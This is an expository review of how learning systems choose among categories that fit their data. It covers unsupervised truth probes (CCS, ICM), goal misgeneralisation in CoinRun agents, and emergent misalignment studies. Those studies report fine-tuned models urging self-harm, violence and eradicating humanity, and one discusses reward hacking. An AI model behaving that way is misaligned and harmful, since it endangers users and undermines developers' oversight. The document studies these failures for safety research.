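All these results also take the distances as given. Scale-invariance means that multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves the grouping unchanged, and k-means satisfies it. The tank grouping changed because the new units stretched only one coordinate, and no theorem about distances can determine which of the two sets of distances was right.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that which clusters are true depends on what they are for. Someone choosing one picture to represent each group in an image database needs groups whose members all lie near a centre. A biologist looking for species needs a method that allows large distances within a group, which k-means penalises, because members of one species can differ greatly in size and live far apart. The variables matter too. Marx defined social classes by who owns the means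 of production, while other researchers use occupation, education or wealth, and a survey that records only some of these limits the classes any method can find in it. Hennig adds that a category can be meaningful without forming a cluster. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way.

### The case for natural clusters

The choice of measure matters less when most reasonable measures produce the same groups, as they probably do for some categories. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky imagines placing every bird in a space where birds that people perceive as more different are further apart. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters close together, eagles and falcons are nearby, and penguins and ostriches are further out. If the space between birds and everything else is nearly empty, a learner can draw the boundary in many slightly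 different places and still sort almost every real animal correctly.

Psychologists have found evidence that everyday categories are like this. *Categorization and Concepts*, by Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, describes studies in which Eleanor Rosch asked people to list the features of things such as chairs, trout and buses. Members of these categories shared far more features than members of broader ones such as furniture. Features also tend to occur together, as a tank's do. For example, animals that fly usually lay eggs and have beaks.

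John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a much more general claim. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), a small amount of information about a system is usually enough to predict its effects far away. A gas in a tank, for instance, contains a vast number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are nearly all that matters to anyone outside. He hypothesizes that these summaries are the concepts people usually use, and that many different kinds of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. If that is right, an AI system that learns to predict the world will form concepts like ours without labels, and its designers will only have to indicate which one they want.

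Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his research programme, distinguishes the claim that learners converge on similar concepts from his mathematical account of what those concepts are. The review gives formal proofs of several of his theorems but also criticises the programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

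### Categories that depend on effects and purposes

Some categories have members with little in common except their relation to people. Goldstone and colleagues mention things to take out of a burning house, which include both children and jewellery. Yudkowsky's example is poison. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, and carrots and water are not, but the difference would be hard to see by examining the substances alone, because it depends on what they do to a human body. Whether something is a chair can also depend on its history. If two objects were identical down to the last molecule, people might still call one a chair because someone carved it to sit on, and the other a rock shaped like a chair.

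Poison is the easier of these cases for a defender of natural clusters. If the data include what happened to people who swallowed each substance, poisons share an important feature that a clustering method could use. But designers would have to know to record these outcomes, which is Hennig's point about variables again.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is harder to answer in this way. He imagines two poisons that each destroy an organ but leave the body breathing. One destroys one kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain. People would call only the brain poison fatal, because they care much more about a brain than about a kidney. Further measurements of the two patients would not reveal that, though records of what people say about brain damage might, as with life support. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values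 themselves are.

### Contrast-consistent search

A language model's training text is full of such records, so a large model may well represent "poison", "fatal" and many other human concepts, whether or not they form natural clusters. The remaining task is to find the representation of the intended concept. Several research groups have tried to do this without labels by searching the model's activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as it processes a text. They have mostly looked for a representation of truth, because developers want to know whether a model's answers are correct even when no human can check.

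Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth in a language model's activations by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe the procedure in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Researchers turn each yes/no question in a list into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations as it processes each one. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and divide each set by its standard deviation. This is meant to remove the obvious difference between the sets, that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".

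Next, the researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Call its output *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. The aim is for these to be the probabilities that each text is true. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

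The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet that condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero.

To classify a question, the researchers average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and check whether the result is above 0.5. This sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". They then choose the assignment that gives an accuracy above 50%, which requires some labelled answers.

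Farquhar and colleagues proved that properties other than truth also have this logical structure. For example, a probe could output *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1 for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, so no probe for truth could achieve a lower loss. The same is true of any other yes/no property of a question. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. For any probe, replacing both outputs with one minus their value on any chosen set of questions leaves this loss unchanged, and the right choice of questions can produce any pattern of yes/no answers.

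The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that training will find one, or even that a weighted sum of activations can compute the number of words in a question. The low-loss probe that training finds depends on the training method's inductive bias, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

In one experiment, researchers tried to separate positive film reviews from negative ones using CCS, k-means with two clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most. All three did well until the researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Their accuracy then fell to 50%, the level of chance. k-means and PCA had sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so had many of the CCS probes, some of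 them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights.

Real data rarely contain random words like "banana", so another experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and added, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes answered questions about companies as Alice would, but k-means and PCA mostly remained accurate.

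A probe trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. The unlabelled methods had found something more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is hard to be sure what those methods found. The results of the film experiment fit a probe that represents Alice's opinion, but they also fit one that only detects whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. The researchers expect better methods to avoid features like "Banana", but think that simulated opinions will remain a problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps to model internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

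### Internal coherence maximisation

Two years later, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had much more success with a method that uses the model's own predictions instead of a probe. Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) searches for a set of labels that make sense together. Its score for a labelled set is

*U* = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

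To measure mutual predictability, the program leaves out each example's label in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives the missing labels. The score is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can pick up, such as "true" for every correct solution to a maths problem. It would also be high if every label were "true", which the count of contradictions is meant to prevent. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

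Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program builds one up gradually. It starts by randomly labelling a few examples, typically eight. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The program keeps any change that raises the score. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this is less likely the larger the drop and the later it comes in the search. The program can return to examples it has already labelled and correct early mistakes. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

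With the Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on the correct labels in two tests, one on the correctness of maths solutions and the other on common misconceptions. On judging which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, it beat training on labels from crowdworkers. It was also 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts had a male author, as good as training on the true labels, while people were about 60% accurate. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiments on copies of the data with the labels removed, and one of the team reproduced the findings with separate code. They also used ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on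 maths and coding.

They then designed a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". The correct answer was always the one with "sun", but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM performed no better than chance.

A large language model can recognise the word "sun", so the test failed because nothing indicated that this was what the person wanted. In the successful tests, the prompt specified the judgement to make, either whether a claim was true or which response was more helpful and harmless, and the model already had concepts matching those words. ICM can therefore work well for applying a concept that people have named and the model already associates with that name. It cannot discover a private or unusual meaning, which a few labelled pairs of poems or a sentence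 about the sun might have conveyed.

### When something else is more prominent

The poem test used a concept that the prompt left out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the prompt names the right concept but the data contain a more salient one. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The paper compared CCS and PCA probes with several other methods, including an "easy-to-hard" probe. This probe is trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the hope is that it will also recognise truth elsewhere. The paper did not test ICM itself, but it included a related method that needs less compute, in which the model labels some examples, uses those labels as a guide for labelling more, and repeats the process. Earlier work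 had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's.

In the first tests, the model had to identify the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem. The researchers added one kind of distracting feature at a time, unrelated to which solution was correct. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given one of the two answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and putting one solution into the past or future tense usually changed it by less than 2.

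Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view did the most harm because it was the most salient feature to the model. That is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately. Unlike the punctuation, a professor's answer to a maths problem is good evidence of the right answer outside an experiment, so giving it some weight is not obviously a mistake.

The tests on real texts avoid this difficulty. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method followed political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, almost every method agreed better with the labels for political leaning than with those for correctness. The only exceptions were methods that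 combined many PCA probes.

The results were similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except repeated self-labelling matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. In both collections, changing the question often did not change which category the method found.

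Another set of tests varied the proportion of correct solutions among the maths examples used for training. CCS was designed for balanced samples, but researchers without labels can't check whether their sample is balanced. If every solution in the sample is correct, every text that calls its solution "true" is right and every text that calls it "false" is wrong. Subtracting the average of each set is meant to remove only the effect of the final word, but in this case it also removes much of the information about truth. As expected, CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse when every solution was correct than on balanced samples. By the same reasoning, they should also have done worse when every solution was incorrect, but they did as well as on balanced samples, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it.

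They also mixed the maths solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. For these tests they used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally a method would give very high scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to the political claims. To measure this, the researchers took an equal mixture of the two kinds of item and calculated how much of the variance in the scores came from differences among the maths scores:

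relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores).

If half the maths scores are +1 and half are −1, and every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the political claims also score +1 or −1 in equal numbers, it falls to 50%. Some methods did well on the maths, with a better than 80% chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. But every method that worked without labels for the task had a relative confidence below 60%, so their scores were about as confident on the political claims as on the maths. CCS made a different error and separated the maths items from the political ones, which is a real grouping in the data but not the intended one. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that such a mixture is unrealistic and makes this error easy.

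Combining many probes, or training one probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labelled task, helped in some of the tests but was not reliable in any of the three areas. The tests also gave the probes an advantage, because the researchers, like Burns and colleagues, used known answers to decide which end of an unlabelled probe's scale counted as "true". A developer might want such a probe to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, but would have no labelled cases of that kind, and so no direct way to find out that the probe had picked up something else.

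## Which of the fitting categories does a trained system adopt?

A training program starts a neural network with some set of internal settings and repeatedly changes them slightly so that the network's outputs match the examples better. The network ends up with whichever hypothesis these changes lead to; the program never lists the hypotheses that fit the sample and chooses one. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the network's inductive bias and to chance, including the random initial settings.

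A common explanation of the bias is that networks tend to learn simple features. In the tank story, averaging the brightness of the pixels is enough to detect a cloudy day, while recognising a tank from any angle takes much more computation, so this tendency would favour "cloudy". A slightly different explanation is that some rules are easier to reach through optimisation. Training strengthens a rule that reduces errors early, and a better rule that takes longer to reduce them may never develop. When developers fine-tune an existing model, the features it already represents also matter, because making more use of one of them probably takes a smaller adjustment than building a new one.

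The theorems described earlier prove that a learner needs some bias, but not which bias a real network has. Experiments can measure which hypothesis a particular network adopted, but explanations of why it did so are usually conjectures, and they are hard to test when they rely on the word "simple". If researchers call a feature simple only because networks learn it first, the explanation is circular.

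### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

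"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the sample could not distinguish between them. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, which they define as an agent getting low reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward from the one its developers used in training. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has instead failed in capability. The researchers count an agent as appearing to pursue a reward if, on average, a program pursuing some reward would be more likely to take the agent's path than a program with no goal would.

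Shah and colleagues extend the term to every kind of learning. They add the condition that the system could pursue the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would get it to do so. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

Even after the coin was moved, more than one goal fitted the agents' behaviour. They might have been heading for the tall wall at the end, for example, but follow-up experiments favoured "go right". Counting coins would not have shown which goal the agents had, because an agent can often get the coin just by moving right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE, a method that makes an agent consider both getting the coin and going right. They found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved right, jumping at random, got it in 55.50%.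 In one level the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a substitute goal when it depends on features that are simpler or that the network's bias favours, or when it is met more often than the intended goal. "Go right" plausibly fits the first description, since an agent can follow it without distinguishing the coin from the scenery. Another of their games rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

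A third game tested which of two visible features the network followed. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. The training mazes fitted both "yellow things" and "diagonal lines", so whether this was a mistake depends on which the designers had wanted.

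Distinguishing cases can be very effective. When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. But a few such cases are not always enough. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. They still relied on the location when the cheese could appear anywhere in a small area around the corner, and stopped only when that area became quite large.

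Shah and colleagues report a similar case from a game in which agents earned reward for collecting apples but none for collecting shields, which protected them from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone, at the expense of apples. The training data contained enough information to show that shields had no value of their own, but an agent that overvalued them still did well in short games, so training did little to correct the error. Agents trained in 100-step games encountered situations without monsters and did not make this mistake. The version space can therefore be a misleading guide to what a network will learn, since training may leave the network with a hypothesis that the sample rules out, if that hypothesis loses little reward in training.

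### Narrow examples and broad changes in language models

A large language model already represents most of the things people write about, so a small set of examples can fit many concepts it already has. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "j + o − 6". Each expression had two unknowns, and the model's part was to ask for their values and then answer. The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first". Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering.

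In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where bad examples in one narrow area produce bad behaviour in many others. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has the same effect. The insecure code examples fit both "writes insecure code" and "harms people", and the model's behaviour moved towards the broader category.

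The examples need not be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers that leaned right in one version and left in another. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and passed automatic moderation. A second language model then scored how far the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, had moved from the original model's. Positive numbers mean a move to the left:

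| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Workplace advice with a diversity focus | 50 | +0.15 |

Everyday preferences about food and holidays shifted too, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Answers from the right-leaning models also favoured turning right over turning left, and clockwise over anticlockwise. When the researchers asked open questions seeking opinions of various groups of people, 28% of the answers from the right-leaning economics model contained extreme views, compared with none from the original model.

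The same pattern appeared on multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, so the judging model probably did not cause it. The size of the effect is less certain. On a separate benchmark built from opinion surveys, the model's partisan score started at 0.05 and moved only to 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. Gemma-3 12B, a smaller model from Google, shifted by −0.04 and +0.09, respectively, on the main test.

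An experiment with sports teams had a messier result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on examples that asked for the model's favourite sports team and gave a team as the answer. One copy's answers were 99 teams from the American South, and the other's were 98 teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, and asked each to rate its support for nine political items, such as positions and parties, from 0 to 9.

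Both models moved away from the original, but usually in the same direction and without a clear partisan lean. Both became more favourable to the right to bear arms and also supported abortion. Both often rated the US immigration enforcement agency 0, where the original rated it 5. Their ratings were more scattered, and their explanations sometimes contradicted the ratings. When the Southern model rated gay marriage at 1, its explanation was sometimes that marriage equality is a basic human right.

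Terry suggests that the models may have learned to state opinions of any kind, which the original model usually declines to do, or may have become less coherent. Either would explain why the two models resemble each other, because both data sets consist of blunt answers to a question about taste. The data sets differed only in the team's region, which seems to have had little effect.

Graham and colleagues got a clear partisan split from another matter of taste, music. But their right-leaning answers presented a conservative, working-class American who likes country music, and their left-leaning ones a progressive who likes pop, indie and hip-hop. A bare list of teams gives a model much less evidence of political leaning. This is only a plausible explanation for the different results, because the two studies also used different models and tests.

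### The dispute over emergent misalignment

On one account of emergent misalignment, fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture. During general training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad examples then makes the villain persona more prominent, which affects the model's answers on every subject.

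Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for such characters in four models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back to near normal. The researchers traced the features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

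*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then compares their effect with that of random directions. It does this to address the possible objection that such features merely describe a model that has already gone wrong.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts, then measured how far the activations for each of the other prompts were from the training average. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful answers to the prompts that had been closest. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. When the researchers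 instructed models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, they found no consistent pattern.

Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment could also differ between models. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%.

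These results are evidence against a single evil persona that takes over everywhere. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which fine-tuning strengthens a persona feature more for prompts that resemble the training data. Vetter and colleagues' interventions show that changing certain features can change the behaviour, which is consistent with what Li and colleagues' distances show about where the behaviour appears.

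Another possible explanation is that the broader category is easier to learn. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Anna Soligo and colleagues, which found that training reaches the general solution, "be harmful", more easily and more stably than the narrow one, "give harmful advice on this topic". Zhang and colleagues tried a few schedules for changing the size of the adjustments during training on risky financial advice, hoping to reach a narrower solution. No schedule produced a model that fitted the examples as well while behaving much better elsewhere. This is consistent with the explanation, but testing a few schedules on one model does not rule out a reachable narrow solution.

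Part of the damage may come from fine-tuning itself, which can overwrite a model's earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some, which is hard to attribute to a villain persona.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment. Many studies use the eight questions from the original work and ask another language model to judge the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unclear concepts, fragile data sets and too few causal tests lead researchers to read too much into a model's behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that an apparently rapid cure largely disappeared once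 they controlled for answer length.

Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded items from the topic of the training data and measured each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The shift is the rise divided by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Across 13 harmful data sets, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's design may explain why it barely shifted, because the fine-tuning method left much of its network unchanged. Each model was trained only once on each data set, so chance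 could also account for some of the differences.

Scores on the original eight questions tracked the overall size of the shift fairly well but often didn't show what had shifted. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but did produce a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Two models with the same score on the eight questions can therefore have learned different things from their examples.

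### How much can developers predict before training?

Some forecasts use only what developers can measure in advance, such as distance from the training data. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.73 for distance, but this makes it look more precise than it is, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer of the network with the best result. The pattern did hold across many layers. Distance also failed to predict the effect of paraphrasing a prompt or adding a random token to the end, and such changes could greatly alter how harmful the answers were. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict its scores on individual questions, and accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation.

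The instructions that accompany the examples also affect how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models from two starting models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. One behaviour was mentioning goblins, and another was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the tests that score its work. For each prompt they measured how far the model's activations lay from those of its default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions. They then trained the behaviour under that prompt and calculated

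narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

Behaviours spread less when the training prompt lay further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also reduced the distance deliberately by training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. Reward hacking that the model later learned under that prompt spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. This is better evidence that distance affects spread than the correlation alone. The researchers offer distance only as a way to rank training prompts, because it does not predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

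Zhao and colleagues also made a behaviour narrower. They trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and added a penalty for changing its responses without that prompt. The rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The model could therefore learn a narrower hypothesis than the one it learned from ordinary fine-tuning.

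The closest numerical relation comes from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and compared how often each model gave such answers inside and outside it. With *p*ᵢₙ and *p*ₒᵤₜ for the two rates, they found that

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.8. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions then scores −0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.3 outside medicine, which means it answers about 62% of those questions unsafely.

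For models trained on medical questions and tested on do-it-yourself questions, one line accounted for 97% of the variation (R² = 0.97) when fine-tuning could change every layer. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned. Changing which layers were fine-tuned changed the line's slope, which was 0.63 for only the first three layers and 0.37 for only the last three. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, and models were about as flattering outside the training domain as inside it.

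This relation is less useful for forecasting than a reader might assume from the 97% figure, because researchers have to fit a separate line for each pair of domains, using models they have already trained, and can learn a new model's rate inside the domain only by training it. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe answers.

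Putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt gives a preview of how training will change it, using less compute. When Graham and colleagues did this with five examples at a time, the prompts reproduced most of the shift on economics and indicated its direction on other subjects. Fine-tuning usually shifted the model further, sometimes on subjects where the prompts had changed nothing. The same method did not reveal the misalignment that fine-tuning on insecure code causes.

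All these methods help developers estimate how far a behaviour will spread once they know which behaviour to look for, but they are much less help in finding out which of the fitting categories a model will adopt. Terry tried to predict this in the case of sports teams, and the prediction failed. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect a shift on a subject nobody thought to include. At present, developers can make a reasonable guess about hypotheses they have already considered, but they usually discover the others only by testing the trained model on cases that happen to distinguish between them.

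## How do the biases of a sample carry over into what is learned?

In the tank story, every tank was photographed under cloud, but most real samples are less lopsided. If a few of the tanks had been photographed in the sun, a learner could in principle use those examples, but the rule "cloudy" would still classify nearly every photograph correctly.

A sample has sampling bias when its cases differ systematically from the cases the concept must cover. Sampling error, by contrast, comes from chance. Someone who photographs ten tanks may happen to find seven old models, but the proportion in a thousand photographs will probably be close to the true one. Taking more photographs in the same way does not reduce sampling bias.

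Bias can enter at several points. A preference data set, for example, records people's choices between two or more answers to the same prompt. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, treat the making of one as a series of random steps, so that the probability of an entry is

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(choice | prompt, answers).

The prompts are biased if, say, most of them come from programmers, and the answers on offer are biased if they all take the same view. Which answers are chosen depends on who makes the choices and what instructions they follow.

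Even when people label photographs one at a time, rather than choosing between alternatives, the selection of photographs and the labels can be biased. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, described several such biases in image collections. Some collections favour street scenes and others landscapes. Photographers tend to take an object from similar angles, and one labeller writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". The negative examples can also be too narrow, because nobody can photograph everything that isn't a car. To test for this, Torralba and Efros trained detectors for cars and people on one collection at a time, then tested them on negatives pooled from six collections. For three popular collections, performance fell by about 20%, apparently because the detectors misclassified some of the unfamiliar negatives as cars or people.

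### Reweighting a lopsided sample

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) defines selection bias as a difference between training and use in P(*s* | *x*), the chance that a given case *x* is selected, where *s* is 1 for a selected case and 0 for any other. McMilin (2024) explains in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* that a model trained on such data learns how labels relate to features among the selected cases, which may differ from how they relate in general.

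Covariate shift is a change in how often each kind of case turns up, while the correct label for any given case stays the same. If the Pentagon photographs more tanks in sunshine than the researchers did, that is covariate shift, because the correct label for those photographs is still "tank". But this holds only if the input *x* is the whole photograph. If the input is only the cloud cover, the correct label for a given input may change, because cloudy pictures nearly always showed tanks in the sample but may not in use.

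The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which counts each example in proportion to how under-represented its kind is:

*w*(*x*) = *p*ᵤₛₑ(*x*) / *p*ₛₐₘₚₗₑ(*x*).

Suppose the sample contains 1,000 photographs, half of them with tanks. The weather is cloudy in 95% of the photographs with tanks and sunny in 95% of those without. Where the system will be used, half the photographs show tanks and half are cloudy, but cloudy photographs are no more likely than sunny ones to show a tank.

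| Kind of photograph | Number in sample | Share of sample | Share in use | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 475 | 47.5% | 25% | 0.526 | 250 |
| Tank, sunny | 25 | 2.5% | 25% | 10 | 250 |
| Empty forest, cloudy | 25 | 2.5% | 25% | 10 | 250 |
| Empty forest, sunny | 475 | 47.5% | 25% | 0.526 | 250 |

The rule "cloudy" sorts 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, so it scores 95% on the sample, but it will be right only half the time in use. With the weights, the 950 photographs it gets right count for 500, and the 50 it gets wrong also count for 500. Its weighted score is therefore 50%, which matches its accuracy in use and requires no new photographs.

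*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) also gives the weight for a case as the overall chance of selection divided by that case's chance of selection. Suppose all four kinds are equally common in the world, and the photographers keep every cloudy tank and sunny forest but only one in 19 of the others. The overall chance of selection is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/19, or about 0.526. Dividing this by 1 gives a weight of 0.526 for cloudy tanks and sunny forests, and dividing it by 1/19 gives a weight of 10 for the others, the same weights as before.

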